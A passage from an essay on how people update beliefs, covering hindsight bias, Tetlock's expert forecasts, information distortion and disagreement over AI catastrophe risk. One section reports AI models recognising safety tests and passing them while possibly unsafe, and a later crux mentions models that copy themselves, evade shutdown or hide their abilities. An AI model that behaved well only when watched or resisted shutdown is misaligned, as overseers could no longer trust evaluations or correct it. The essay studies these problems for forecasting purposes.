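| 10% (the true prior) | 6.0 |
| 20% | 2.7 |
| 40% | 1.0 |

Remembering a prior of 10% as 20% divides the implied likelihood ratio by 2.25, whatever the posterior. So if people's memory of their prior drifts towards their present belief, the evidence will look weaker than they found it at the time. Someone who wants to seem open-minded may make the opposite error and claim to have started out more sceptical than they were.

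### Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow

People tend to remember their earlier probability estimates as closer to the known outcome than they were, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) ran the first well-known test of such memories, reported in *I Knew It Would Happen*. In 1972 they asked students at two Israeli universities to give probabilities for fifteen possible outcomes of President Nixon's visit to China, his visit to the Soviet Union, or both. The outcomes included Nixon meeting Mao at least once and the two superpowers agreeing on a joint space programme.

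Between two weeks and about eight months later, the same students unexpectedly had to fill in the questionnaire again, trying to give the same probabilities as before. They then said which events they thought had happened. This last step mattered because the students often disagreed with one another and with the newspapers about what had happened.

About three-quarters of the students mostly remembered their probabilities as higher than they were for events they believed had happened. This bias was more common after several months (84% of students) than after two weeks (67%). For events they believed had not happened, only 57% mostly remembered their probabilities as lower than they were, which could easily be chance. Fischhoff and Beyth suggested that people may pay less attention to things that fail to happen.

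They also fitted a line to the typical memories of events that students thought had happened:

remembered probability = 54 + 0.37 × original probability

By this line, people would remember an original 30% as 65%, which probably exaggerates the bias. Events that happened had mostly received high probabilities, so a low answer for one of them was more likely to be a mistake, and a second answer would tend to be higher even from someone who never learned the outcome. Some points on the graph also came from five or fewer answers. The count of students is less open to these problems.

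Later research points to a smaller effect. In 1991 Jay Christensen-Szalanski and Cynthia Willham pooled 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and giving it a higher probability. In 2004 Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues pooled 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. If people's estimates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, this effect is a shift of about ten points, enough for someone who predicted 10% to remember predicting 20%. Both figures mix memories of real predictions with guesses by people who had never made one.

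### Remembering and reconstructing

People asked for a probability they gave earlier may remember the number or may work out what they would have said. Fischhoff and Beyth allowed both, telling students who could not remember a figure to give the one they would have given on the eve of the visit.

Another 64 students had missed the first questionnaire, so they could only reconstruct what they would have predicted. Fischhoff and Beyth compared their answers with the median predictions of the students who had completed it. About two-thirds of them showed the bias for events they thought had happened, close to the share among students who had made predictions. Reconstruction is therefore enough to produce the bias, and writing down a prediction did little to prevent it when people could no longer see what they had written.

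Fischhoff and Beyth proposed two ways this could happen. People may try to return to their earlier state of mind but remain partly stuck in the present one. Or they may start from how likely the outcome seems now and adjust downwards by too little.

Learning an outcome can be a good reason to think it was more likely than it had seemed. Suppose an urn holds an unknown mixture of red and blue balls, and the first four draws give two of each. If every mixture was equally likely at first, the chance of blue on the fifth draw is 50%. If that ball is blue, the chance of blue on any draw should now be 57%. But the students had to report what they had said before the visit, which the outcome could not change.

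The bias also hides mistakes that people could learn from. Of the events that students had given no chance, 10% happened, as far as the students knew. Yet hardly any of the events they remembered rating below 30% had happened. Fischhoff and Beyth describe someone who gave an event 30%, saw it happen, and remembers saying 50%. This person may resolve to prepare better for events rated at 50%, and will be unprepared when another event rated at 30% happens. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence thought this described its own analysts, who rarely seem, or let themselves seem, very surprised.

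### Noticing a change of mind

Hindsight bias requires an outcome, and many arguments never get one. Memory can drift towards a person's present opinion anyway.

In 1973 George Goethals and Richard Reckman published an experiment on high-school students' opinions about busing children to integrate schools. Some days after giving their opinions, students discussed the issue in small groups. The students in each group agreed with one another, but a confederate of the experimenters joined them with persuasive arguments for the other side. Many students changed their minds. The experimenters then asked students to recall their original answers, and reminded them that the answers were on file. Students who had not been in these discussions recalled their answers accurately. Among those who had, the students who were originally in favour of busing remembered having been, on average, against it.

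These students would have reported hardly any update. If someone moves from 30% to 60% but remembers having always thought 60%, their actual update implies a likelihood ratio of 3.5, while the one they report implies a ratio of 1. Michael Wolfe and Todd Williams found a similar effect in 2018 among people who had read a one-sided text about whether spanking works. They remembered their earlier beliefs as closer to their new ones than they had been.

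People can also make the opposite error and exaggerate how much they have changed. Michael Conway and Michael Ross reported in 1984 that students who took a study-skills course remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time. The course had done little for their grades, but they expected to have improved, and their memories fitted that expectation. Someone who takes pride in changing their mind might exaggerate an update in the same way, though the students were recalling skills rather than probabilities.

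### Experts who committed themselves in advance

A researcher can avoid relying on memory by asking people beforehand how they would respond to an outcome. The psychologist Philip Tetlock did this with political experts as part of a project that ran for almost twenty years. Its full data set, published in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, covers about 29,000 predictions by 284 experts.

Tetlock asked experts to make what he called reputational bets. They stated how confident they were in their own understanding of a situation and in the most important rival view, and how likely an event was if their own view was correct and if the rival was. The last two answers give a likelihood ratio, so the experts had in effect promised an update. After the outcome, Tetlock asked them again how confident they were.

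Suppose an expert is 80% confident in their own view of a government's prospects and 20% confident in a rival view. On the expert's view, the government has a 20% chance of falling within five years, and on the rival view it has a 70% chance. If the government falls in that time, the evidence favours the rival view by 3.5:1, so the expert's confidence in their own view should drop from 80% to 53% (from odds of 4:1 to 1.14:1).

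Few experts updated their beliefs as they had promised. Tetlock placed them on a scale from "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, to "foxes", who draw on many smaller ones and are quicker to doubt themselves. LeCompte's review of Tetlock's book, also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, gives the average size of their updates. After a failed forecast, foxes moved 59% of the distance that Bayes' theorem required and hedgehogs 19%. After a successful one, foxes moved 60% and hedgehogs 80%. Jason Collins's blog post *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* gives the same two figures for failures. Some hedgehogs became more confident after being wrong.

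The table applies these averages to the expert who starts at 80%, assuming that each outcome has a likelihood ratio of 3.5 for or against the expert's view.

| Outcome | Bayes' theorem | Fox | Hedgehog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed forecast | 53% | 64% | 75% |
| Successful forecast | 93% | 88% | 91% |
| A success, then a failure | 80% | 76% | 87% |

The foxes, unlike the hedgehogs, look like the cautious people in the chip experiments, who move too little in both directions. In the last row, the two outcomes cancel, so the expert should end up where they began, but the hedgehog ends up more confident. A long run of mixed results would make a hedgehog nearly certain.

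These percentages compare experts' updates with the ones they had promised, so they don't show whether the promised ratios were accurate. An expert who promised too large an update might be right to make a smaller one. Most experts had given little thought to the rival view until Tetlock asked about it. According to Collins, they almost always forecast as if their own view were correct. On that assumption, the expert in the example would have put the chance of the government's fall at 20%, although their own answers imply 30%.

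### Were the excuses reasonable?

Experts whose forecasts had failed gave Tetlock reasons for not changing their minds, which he called belief-system defences. LeCompte lists seven. Some experts said that the test had been logically flawed, that an improbable outside shock had intervened, that the event had almost happened, or that it would still happen later. Others said that politics was hopelessly unpredictable, that they had made the right mistake given the stakes, or that they had been unlucky.

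Some of these can be good arguments. If an expert predicted what would happen after a reform and the reform never took place, the outcome doesn't test the prediction. A near miss can also be weak evidence. In Quebec's 1995 referendum, voters rejected sovereignty by 50.6% to 49.4%. Suppose one view had given Yes a 60% chance and a rival view had given it 20%. A No vote then favours the rival by 80 to 40, or 2:1. But if both views had given a 10% chance to a No win by about one percentage point, the actual result favours neither.

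But if the narrow result doesn't count against people who predicted Yes, it doesn't count in favour of people who predicted No either. Collins reports that experts often called their own failed predictions near misses, but almost none asked for their rivals' failed predictions to be excused in the same way.

Shocks and bad luck are harder to accept as excuses, because the expert's probabilities already allow for them. An expert who gives a government a 20% chance of falling even if their view is correct has included the assassinations and market crashes that might bring it down, so blaming a crash afterwards counts it twice. A forecast for the next five years also allows for the chance that a collapse comes in year six, so "it will still happen" is a weaker reply from someone who made that forecast than from someone who predicted a collapse at some point.

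An expert can reasonably update less than promised if the outcome shows that the original numbers were careless and the promised ratio was too far from 1. But an expert who distrusts the ratio after a failure should distrust it equally after a success. The foxes' 59% and 60% fit this kind of even discounting, while the hedgehogs' 19% and 80% are very hard to defend this way. The claim that politics is unpredictable doesn't justify the hedgehogs' uneven updates either, because it would make successes as uninformative as failures. Having made the "right mistake" is a reason for having acted as one did, but it has no bearing on which view is true.

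Tetlock also tried giving the excuses some credit when he scored the forecasts. Partial credit for near misses helped hedgehogs more than foxes, because hedgehogs had more misses to excuse, but only implausibly large adjustments made the two groups equally accurate. Hedgehogs also tended to see the distant past as inevitable and the recent past, in which they had made forecasts, as full of accidents. In *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* (2012), a chapter first printed in 2002, Tetlock found that experts who strongly preferred simple explanations and definite conclusions were the most prone to overconfidence and to holding on to their beliefs.

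Some experts didn't need to excuse their errors because they didn't remember being wrong. They recalled their own forecasts as more accurate than they had been, and their rivals' as less accurate. Hedgehogs did this more than foxes, and one hedgehog suggested to Tetlock that forgetting might be useful because it unclutters the mind.

A false memory can also make people think they kept a promise to update when they didn't. The expert who gave the government a 20% chance of falling might later remember having said 40%. The ratio in favour of the rival would then seem to be 70 to 40, or 1.75, which calls for lowering their confidence from 80% to about 70%. An expert who does this will believe they followed Bayes' theorem exactly, but they will have made less than two-fifths of the update they promised.

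### Writing it down

The obvious remedy is a written record, which the essay *Hindsight bias* recommends. To make an update checkable, the record must include the prior, the probability of the evidence under each view, and a definition of the evidence that specifies in advance how to treat a near miss or a late arrival. People also need to have the record in front of them when they look back. Tetlock found that asking experts to imagine how else events could have unfolded from the actual starting conditions moved their recalled forecasts part of the way back towards their original ones.

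Forecasting tournaments routinely record what people predicted. In a tournament that the American intelligence community sponsored from 2011, teams gave probabilities on more than 200 questions, such as oil prices and changes of leadership, and the organisers scored every forecast against the outcome. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues report in *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) that members of the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, were about as free of overconfidence as weather forecasters. The experts in Tetlock's earlier study had been overconfident, but they had answered anonymously, with no winners or losers.

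Tetlock and colleagues think the threat to a bad forecaster's reputation may explain the difference. This is plausible, but the project also trained people, put them in teams and promoted the best 2%, so we can't tell how much the records and scores contributed by themselves. The forecasters still underreacted to news. Overreaction caused errors too, but underreaction was the bigger problem.

Recording people's commitments isn't enough to make them update as promised. Tetlock recorded the hedgehogs' commitments, and they still moved only a fifth as far as they had said they would. Forecasting tournaments add a public score, and questions with fixed dates leave less room for excuses about timing.

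A tournament record also contains less than a reputational bet. It does include the prior and the posterior, so the implied likelihood ratio doesn't depend on anyone's memory. But if a forecaster goes from 10% to 40% in the week of a summit, the ratio of 6 covers everything they learned or reconsidered that week. To find out how strong they thought the summit was as evidence, someone would have had to ask them beforehand.

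## Do people choose likelihood ratios to fit a conclusion they already hold?

Asking people for a likelihood ratio when the evidence arrives avoids errors from misremembering the prior, but they may still choose the ratio to fit their conclusion. Someone who already feels that the answer should be 90% can pick whatever ratio gives that answer and still pass a test of coherence.

### Three ways to arrive at 3:1

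Suppose an analyst is judging whether a country will attack its neighbour, and learns that its army has cancelled all leave. She says this favours an attack by 3:1. She may have used the correct method, which is to compare how likely the army is to cancel leave with and without a planned attack. She may have had a final probability in mind and chosen a ratio that would produce it. Or she may have tried to judge the report by itself, but found it more ominous because she already expected an attack.

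Researchers can't tell from a single answer which of these happened, but they can by changing the prior. Suppose she wants to end at 90%. From a prior of 50% she needs a ratio of 9:1, and from 80% she needs only 2.25:1. A higher prior lowers her ratio if she is adjusting it to reach 90%, but raises it if her belief makes the evidence seem stronger.

| Test | Judges the ratio first | Adjusts it to fit a total | Belief colours the evidence |
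|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the prior | Same ratio | Lower ratio | Higher ratio |
| Hide the running total | Same ratio | Harder to adjust | Ratio still leans towards the belief |
| Show the report before the rest of the case | Same ratio | Nothing to adjust to | No belief to lean towards |

### Hiding the running total

Edwards had wanted to hide the running total from PIP operators, and his team tested the idea with eleven of the 34 students from the four-system experiment. All eleven now used levers to give likelihood ratios. Six saw the running probabilities of peace and the five wars on a screen, which changed as they moved the levers. The other five saw only the probabilities that the current report would imply if all six hypotheses had started out equally likely. Both groups worked through nine crises, most of which the team had rewritten to point more strongly towards one hypothesis.

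The groups' final odds correlated at 0.91, so the groups agreed well about which wars the evidence favoured. But the students who saw the running total reached less extreme conclusions. On a logarithmic scale, their odds had a slope of 0.65 against the other group's, and the fitted line predicts that they would reach about 10:1 for a war when the others reached 100:1. Edwards's team inferred that these students were to some extent setting the levers to get the display they wanted.

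That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Even if the two groups' odds had been equally extreme, the slope would have been 0.91, because the correlation wasn't perfect. The students also varied widely. Of the 2,700 ratios each student gave, the number at least as strong as 1.4:1 was 2, 22, 28, 57, 157 and 261 among those who saw the total, and 18, 54, 100, 129 and 210 among those who didn't.

The 261 came from an erratic student whose answers to a practice crisis barely correlated (0.12) with his answers to the same crisis before the first experiment. He also gave 113 of the 136 ratios in his group that were stronger than 2.5:1. Edwards's team pointed out that excluding him would widen the difference between the groups. But the three lowest counts in his group came from students who had spent the first experiment judging overall odds. The other group had only one such student, so habits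 from that experiment could explain part of the difference.

The first experiment also provides a check on this suspicion, because Edwards's team calculated a coefficient for how much each student's ratios depended on the odds just before the report, using logarithms of both. A positive coefficient means that the student leaned towards the current conclusion, a negative one means that the student leaned against it, and zero means no dependence. The coefficients ranged from −0.147 to 0.082, and 28 of the 34 were between −0.03 and 0.03. They were closest to zero in the PIP group, which saw no running total.

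The team found this gratifying, but even small coefficients have a large effect over 60 reports. With a coefficient of −0.03, each new ratio cancels 3% of the current log odds, so only about a sixth of the first report's effect remains at the end. The coefficient could also be near zero because a student toned down some ratios to keep the total moderate and exaggerated others to support the favourite, so that the two tendencies offset each other. The result makes heavy adjustment by the PIP group unlikely, but it can't rule out a modest amount. Edwards's team did not report the same calculation for the second experiment, where it would have tested their explanation directly.

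### Reading evidence in favour of the leader

People can still have an opinion when the total is hidden. Russo, Medvec and Meloy (1996), in *The distortion of information during decisions*, found that people read new information as favouring whichever option they already preferred, which psychologists call information distortion. This happened whether the experimenters had planted the preference or it had developed during the experiment.

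In the usual experiment, people read about two options one item at a time. They rate how strongly each item favours one option over the other, then say which option is ahead. Researchers often compare these ratings with those of a control group that rates the same items without having to choose.

In a version that comes close to asking for a likelihood ratio, Russo and Yong asked people whether to invest in a resort hotel, a decision that depended only on the probability that the hotel would fail. After each item of evidence, people rated how diagnostic it was and then gave a new probability. Their current leaning biased the ratings. *Bayesian Revision vs. Information Distortion* (2018) explains that this is a problem for Bayes' theorem, which requires the prior and the new evidence to contribute independently. Here the prior counts twice, once by itself and again through its effect on how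 people judge the evidence. The experiments with chips could hardly have revealed this, because a person's leaning doesn't change whether a chip looks red or blue.

A small bias in each likelihood ratio compounds over many reports. Someone who starts 60% confident in a hypothesis and rates ten neutral reports at 1.2:1 each in its favour will end about 90% confident, when they should have stayed at 60%.

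*Predecisional Information Distortion* (DeKay, 2015) reports that changing the order of the information typically shifts the share of people choosing an option by 20 to 30 percentage points, even though everyone eventually sees the same items. In one of DeKay's own experiments, some items were identical for both options, such as two apartments that each had a "tasteful, newly renovated" interior. People still read these items as favouring the option they preferred.

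Planting a belief has a similar effect. *Understanding pretrial publicity* describes a mock trial with 116 students, some of whom had seen publicity damaging to the defendant. Those who had seen it read the testimony as more favourable to the prosecution than the other students did, and this difference statistically accounted for the publicity's effect on their verdicts. Someone aiming for a fixed total would do the opposite, since a juror who starts out more suspicious needs less from the testimony to reach it.

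Asking people after every item which option is ahead is probably not the main cause of the bias. *Assessing the sensitivity of information distortion to four potential influences* tested this with 223 people making risky choices. Removing those questions did not significantly change their final choices.

Professionals do this too, though not always in the same way. In *Information distortion in physicians' diagnostic judgments*, Kostopoulou, Keenan and colleagues gave 102 physicians three cases, each with two competing diagnoses. The opening information favoured one diagnosis, and the physicians then rated symptoms and findings that favoured neither. In later studies that DeKay reviews, physicians mostly underrated the evidence's support for the rival diagnosis rather than overrating its support for the leading one. Nurek and Kostopoulou (2016) point out in *What You Find Depends on How You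 Measure It* that the usual rating cannot separate the two. The distinction hardly matters for a likelihood ratio, because the ratio rises whether physicians lower the likelihood of the evidence under the rival diagnosis or raise it under the leading one.

People don't notice that they are doing this. *Bayesian Revision vs. Information Distortion* reports that when experimenters explain the bias and ask people how much of it they have just shown, their answers have almost no correlation with the actual amount. An analyst who sincerely says that she judged the report on its own may therefore be wrong.

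Most of these experiments used rating scales with nine or eleven points, and nobody knows how to convert a shift on such a scale into a likelihood ratio. The experiments show that the bias is common and which way it goes, but not whether it would turn a likelihood ratio of 3:1 into 3.3:1 or 6:1.

### Verdicts that reshape the evidence

Another group of experiments measures people's opinion of the evidence before they know what it is for. Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, had students rate statements about unrelated situations on a scale from −5 to 5. One statement was that the Internet is like a newspaper, and another was that it is like a telephone system. The students then acted as judges in a libel case brought by a software company, Quest, against Jack Smith, an investor who had criticised the company on an Internet bulletin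 board shortly before it went bankrupt. The statements they had rated earlier were now used as arguments for one side or the other.

Of the 48 students in the main analysis, 26 decided for Quest and 22 for Smith, and most were very confident. Before they read the case, average agreement with Quest's side was 0.37 among those who later chose Quest and −0.20 among those who later chose Smith. Afterwards the averages were 1.42 and −1.56, so the gap grew from about 0.6 points to about 3.0. Holyoak and Simon call this a coherence shift, because the separate opinions had come to fit each other and the verdict.

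Half of these students rated the arguments an extra time, while they believed they were waiting for another judge's ruling. Their ratings had already shifted by then, so the shift wasn't just an attempt to justify a final verdict. But they had been asked for a preliminary leaning just before that, so the ratings may still have followed a conclusion.

The growing gap could also arise because people who are persuaded by Quest's arguments rate them more highly and then reasonably decide for Quest. But this doesn't explain how the separate issues became linked. Holyoak and Simon calculated 21 correlations among the six issues and the verdict. Only 2 were reliably positive beforehand, but 20 were afterwards. Students who thought Smith's message was unfounded now also tended to think that the Internet was like a newspaper, although neither point supports the other.

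Their third experiment tested cause and effect by changing Smith's past. Half of the 64 students read that he had a record of honest criticism, and the other half read that he had harmed and libelled companies. Quest won 28% of verdicts against the honest Smith and 78% against the dishonest one. Average opinions on the issues other than his motive started almost equal in the two groups, but ended at −0.71 with the honest Smith and 0.93 with the dishonest one.

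Some of that is reasonable, because a man with a record of libel is more likely to have posted an unfounded message. His character is irrelevant to whether the Internet is like a newspaper and whether society should regulate speech on it, so those two issues are the fairest test. Opinions on both moved in the predicted direction, but neither difference was statistically reliable. The experiment gives good evidence that people's opinions on one issue influence their opinions on others, and weaker evidence that this happens when the issues are logically unrelated.

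A larger study found the same pattern. In *Constraint Satisfaction Processes in Social Reasoning*, Read, Snow and Simon (2003) had 334 people judge a murder case online after rating similar evidence in unrelated stories. People's verdicts accounted for about 38% of the variation in changes to their ratings of the facts, and about 15% of the variation in changes to their general beliefs, such as whether people can usually identify someone they have seen once or twice. In a companion study about whether a couple would marry, ratings of the facts shifted but general beliefs didn't. Telling people that the task measured their social intelligence made no difference.

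Simon, Snow and Read, in *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories*, found that the shifts stayed much the same when they varied the strength of the evidence or the standard of proof. When people changed their minds about the verdict, their view of the facts changed to match.

Glöckner, Betsch and Schindler (2008), in *Coherence Shifts in Probabilistic Inference Tasks*, studied a judgment closer to diagnosticity, namely how often people think a weather forecast is right. People used several well-known forecasts to choose between holiday destinations. They came to rate forecasts that supported their choice as more accurate and those that contradicted it as less accurate.

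### When the prior should affect the judgment

Not every change of this kind is a mistake. Simon and Read (2023), in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, state the usual rule that conclusions should not alter the evidence, but allow an exception when the evidence interacts with something logically relevant.

Suppose there is an even chance that the man leaving an office was the defendant, and a witness who is right 80% of the time identifies him. The probability rises to 80%. If independent fingerprint evidence also favours his presence by 4:1, the probability rises to 94%. The fingerprint evidence makes it more likely that the witness was correct, but the identification's likelihood ratio is still 4:1. Participants in the murder study had to say whether the identification made it likely that the man was the defendant, and a careful person might reasonably have included the other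 evidence in the answer. The shift in general beliefs is harder to defend, because one case is very little evidence of how well people identify strangers.

A surprising report can also justify trusting its source less. Suppose a new informant is equally likely to be careful or guessing. A careful informant is right 90% of the time, and a guessing one is right half the time. The new informant reports that an attack is coming. He would report this 70% of the time if an attack is planned and 30% of the time if not, so the report's likelihood ratio is 2.3:1, whatever the prior probability of an attack.

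The prior probability of an attack does affect what the report shows about the informant. If an attack was 50% likely, the chance that he is careful stays at 50%. If it was only 1% likely, that chance falls to 18%, and his next report, on an unrelated question, should get a ratio of 1.3:1 instead of 2.3:1. But reducing the ratio for the first report as well would count the improbability of an attack twice, since the prior odds already include it.

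Scientists face this problem when a result contradicts their theory. *Bayesian Revision vs. Information Distortion* cites Kevin Dunbar's observation that research biologists often blamed unexpected results on mistakes in collecting the data. They may often have been right, but their judgment was biased if they would have looked less hard for a mistake in a result that supported their theory.

### Blind judging and other safeguards

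Hiding the running total from the judge is easy and makes it harder to adjust the ratios deliberately, but the judge still remembers the earlier evidence and will have formed a view. Edwards's experiment had no right answers, so it can't show that judges who couldn't see the total were more accurate.

Judging each item before the case begins has better support. Kurt Carlson and Lisa Pearo found that distortion fell almost to zero when people had evaluated the information in advance, outside any decision. An analyst could do something similar by stating a ratio for each report before seeing the others. She couldn't then tell whether a newspaper story merely repeated an embassy's report, so someone would have to check for shared sources afterwards.

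Varying the order of the evidence between judges should stop them from all leaning towards the same hypothesis because it happened to lead early on, but it doesn't remove any individual judge's bias. Showing all the evidence at once reduces distortion, according to *Bayesian Revision vs. Information Distortion*. It doesn't eliminate it, since Holyoak and Simon's students could look back over the whole case while they decided and their opinions still shifted. Payment seems to increase distortion, even when people earn it for evaluating each item accurately.

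Boyle and colleagues found no distortion in groups whose members favoured different options, because the members challenged one another's reading of the evidence. Once all the members favoured the same option, distortion became substantially greater than in individuals.

A more thorough safeguard is to give each report to a different judge, who sees nothing else and so has no earlier opinion to defend. Distortion experiments do nearly this with their control groups, and researchers treat those groups' average ratings as undistorted. The ratings can still be inaccurate, because a judge who sees only one report can forget the alternative hypothesis or overrate weak evidence.

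## Can forecasters give reliable likelihood ratios for evidence about AI risk?

Hiding the running total can help keep a judge's conclusion from influencing a likelihood ratio, but it can't show whether the ratio is right. In medicine, researchers could check the ratios by following patients until they knew who was ill. Nobody can do that for the hypothesis that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe by 2100, because the answer may be decades away and, if the hypothesis is true, there may be nobody alive to check.

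### What a score can check

Evidence about AI risk arrives much sooner than the answer. A new model passes or fails a safety test, and a forecaster who gave a probability of passing gets a score. But that probability mixes both likelihoods with the prior:

P(pass) = P(safe) × P(pass if safe) + P(unsafe) × P(pass if unsafe)

Suppose one forecaster thinks a model is 80% likely to be safe, and that it would pass a test 95% of the time if safe and 30% of the time if unsafe. A second forecaster thinks the model is 50% likely to be safe, and that it would pass 95% of the time if safe and 69% of the time if unsafe. Both therefore forecast an 82% chance of a pass, and they will get the same score on that forecast whether the model passes or fails. Yet the first thinks a pass favours "safe" by 3.2:1, and the second by 1.4:1.

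Developers can partly get around this by building models with known faults and counting how many pass. That gives a measured likelihood, like the share of sick patients whom a medical test misses. But the planted faults have to resemble faults that would arise by accident, just as the known cases used to calibrate a handwriting examiner have to resemble the new case.

### A clean result from a model that recognises tests

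The first forecaster's ratio of 3.2:1 would raise the probability that the model is safe from 80% to 93%. If an unsafe model can tell when it is being tested, and behaves well enough to pass 90% of the time, the ratio falls to 0.95/0.90, or 1.06. The same clean result then raises the probability only from 80% to 81%.

Recent models show signs of recognising tests. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2's outputs mentioned suspicion of a test more often than those of its other recent models, and said this makes behaviour in real use harder to predict (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, found that an early version's outputs mentioned a possible alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

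Neither finding establishes the missing likelihood, which is how often an unsafe model would pass. A model that suspects a test may behave as it would have anyway, and a safe model may be as suspicious as an unsafe one. Two forecasters can therefore accept everything Anthropic reported and still disagree, one putting that likelihood at 30% and the other at 90%.

A forecaster who isn't sure whether an unsafe model would recognise tests should average the two pass rates. If it is equally likely to recognise them or not, it passes 60% of the time, and a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 1.6:1. A second clean result has a ratio of only 1.3:1, because an unsafe model that has passed once is more likely to be one that recognises tests. Repeating the same kind of test therefore adds less evidence than multiplying the first ratio by itself would suggest.

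### Twenty-two forecasters and a ratio of 208

The most detailed record of how people update on AI risk comes from a project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, and reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The worried group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

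The participants read, argued online and met in pairs on video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant spent 31. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The worried group's median forecast had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%.

The final medians are odds of 1:4 and about 1:832. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio that would take a sceptic to the worried group's position:

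(1/4) ÷ (1/832) = 208

Evidence could close the gap, but it would take either one very strong piece or many moderate ones. In Edwards's exercise, six or seven red chips in a row would be enough. The gap was 333 at the start.

The figure of 208 doesn't show where the disagreement comes from. The groups may have started with different priors, judged the same evidence differently, or both. Their reference classes suggest that priors account for some of it. The sceptics tended to start from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the many species that died out after a more intelligent one, such as humans, arrived. The gap isn't typical of experts in general, because the organisers chose people who disagreed.

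Most of the narrowing came from the worried group, and not all of it came from the debate. Six members of that group lowered their forecasts, and three of the six gave the response of governments and the public to AI as the reason. One went from 60% to 30%, another from 25% to 20% and the third from 21% to 18%. These changes imply likelihood ratios of 3.5:1, 1.3:1 and 1.2:1 against catastrophe. Either the first person treated much the same kind of news as far stronger evidence than the others did, or that person was also reacting to something else. Nobody asked them for a ratio, so we can't tell which.

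Such stubbornness also occurs outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their opponents. About 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. A less expert audience changed their views further and faster. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a talk and discussion at Harvard raised the audience's median probability of catastrophe from advanced AI, if it were developed unimpeded, from 50% to 70%. The implied ratio is 2.3:1, the same as for a single red chip. The study also gives a ratio of 3,734:1, which measures the statistical evidence that answers shifted, not how dangerous AI is. People who already knew the subject changed their views less, which is reasonable if they had heard the arguments before.

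### One event, opposite ratios

Participants in the 2023 project also said how they would update if certain events happened by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues call these events cruxes. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude that the best models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the real world.

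Each participant gave their current probability of catastrophe and their probability if the event happens, so the implied likelihood ratio is easy to calculate. The table shows four participants, using their aliases from the report.

| Participant | Catastrophe by 2100 | If METR finds these abilities | Implied likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim, sceptic | 0.02% | 5% | 263:1 for catastrophe |
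| Gus, sceptic | 0.5% | 5% | 10:1 for catastrophe |
| Yael, worried | 22.9% | 30.5% | 1.5:1 for catastrophe |
| Ume, worried | 60% | 3% | 48:1 against catastrophe |

Ume defended this seemingly perverse answer by reasoning that a dangerous model clever enough to do all this would hide its abilities, so a model that demonstrates them openly is probably safe. Kim imagined an AI virus that nobody can find or remove. If METR made this finding, eight of the 11 worried participants would become more worried and three less worried. Nine sceptics would become more worried and two would not change their minds.

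The same thing happened with a question about whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Vincent's answers imply that such growth would be evidence for catastrophe by 3.5:1, because it would show that AI had become very powerful. Stella's answers imply that it would be evidence against catastrophe by 11:1. Stella had read the small print, which excluded anything produced by AI outside human control, and concluded that such growth would mean people had learned to control AI.

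So at least some of the disagreement is about what the event would be, rather than how strong it is as evidence. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that someone who expects dangerous AI may picture an alarming version of "an AI resists being shut down", while someone who doesn't may picture a technicality. "Catastrophe" has the same problem as Edwards's "some other major conflict", since it covers several routes to disaster and people weight them differently.

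Group medians hide most of this and can mislead. The median update among individual sceptics, if METR found these abilities, was from 0.1% to 0.25%, a ratio of 2.5:1. Comparing the group's median forecast of 0.1% with its median forecast of 1% given that finding suggests a ratio of 10:1, but those two medians may come from different people.

Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like them would change their minds. If at least three of five well-known alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the worried group's median would fall to 6%, while the sceptics' median wouldn't change. It can be sensible to defer to people who will have seen new evidence, but anyone who updates on those people's estimates and then on the evidence behind the estimates will count that evidence twice.

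### Why the cruxes close so little of the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues use Yael and a sceptic called Blake as a typical pair of participants. On average, the METR question would reduce their disagreement by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The gap would widen to 30.3 points if METR finds the abilities and narrow if it doesn't, because Yael would then drop to 19.4% and Blake would hardly move.

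The Forecasting Research Institute suggests in its summary that this was to be expected, because people who disagree a lot would already disagree less if one question could settle the matter. That isn't always true, because two people may agree completely about what an event would mean but disagree about how likely it is. They will then agree once they know whether it happened. The project found few cases like that.

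The cruxes can still show which group understands AI better in the short run. The worried group's median probability for the METR finding was 25% and the sceptics' was 1%. If METR reports the finding by 2030, that will favour the worried group's forecasts by 25:1. If it doesn't, that will favour the sceptics' by 99:75, or about 1.3:1. The groups gave probabilities of 65% and 70% that AI would reach a certain level at coding, so the outcome can hardly favour either. Even a ratio of 25:1 would compare only how well the groups predicted METR's findings, which is indirect evidence about what happens by 2100.

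### A commitment about the Mathematical Olympiad

In February 2022 two prominent writers on AI risk, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, estimated the probability that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky, who expects more abrupt progress than Christiano, said at least 16%. *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market page on the question, records that Christiano said 8%, and 4% for solving the hardest problem.

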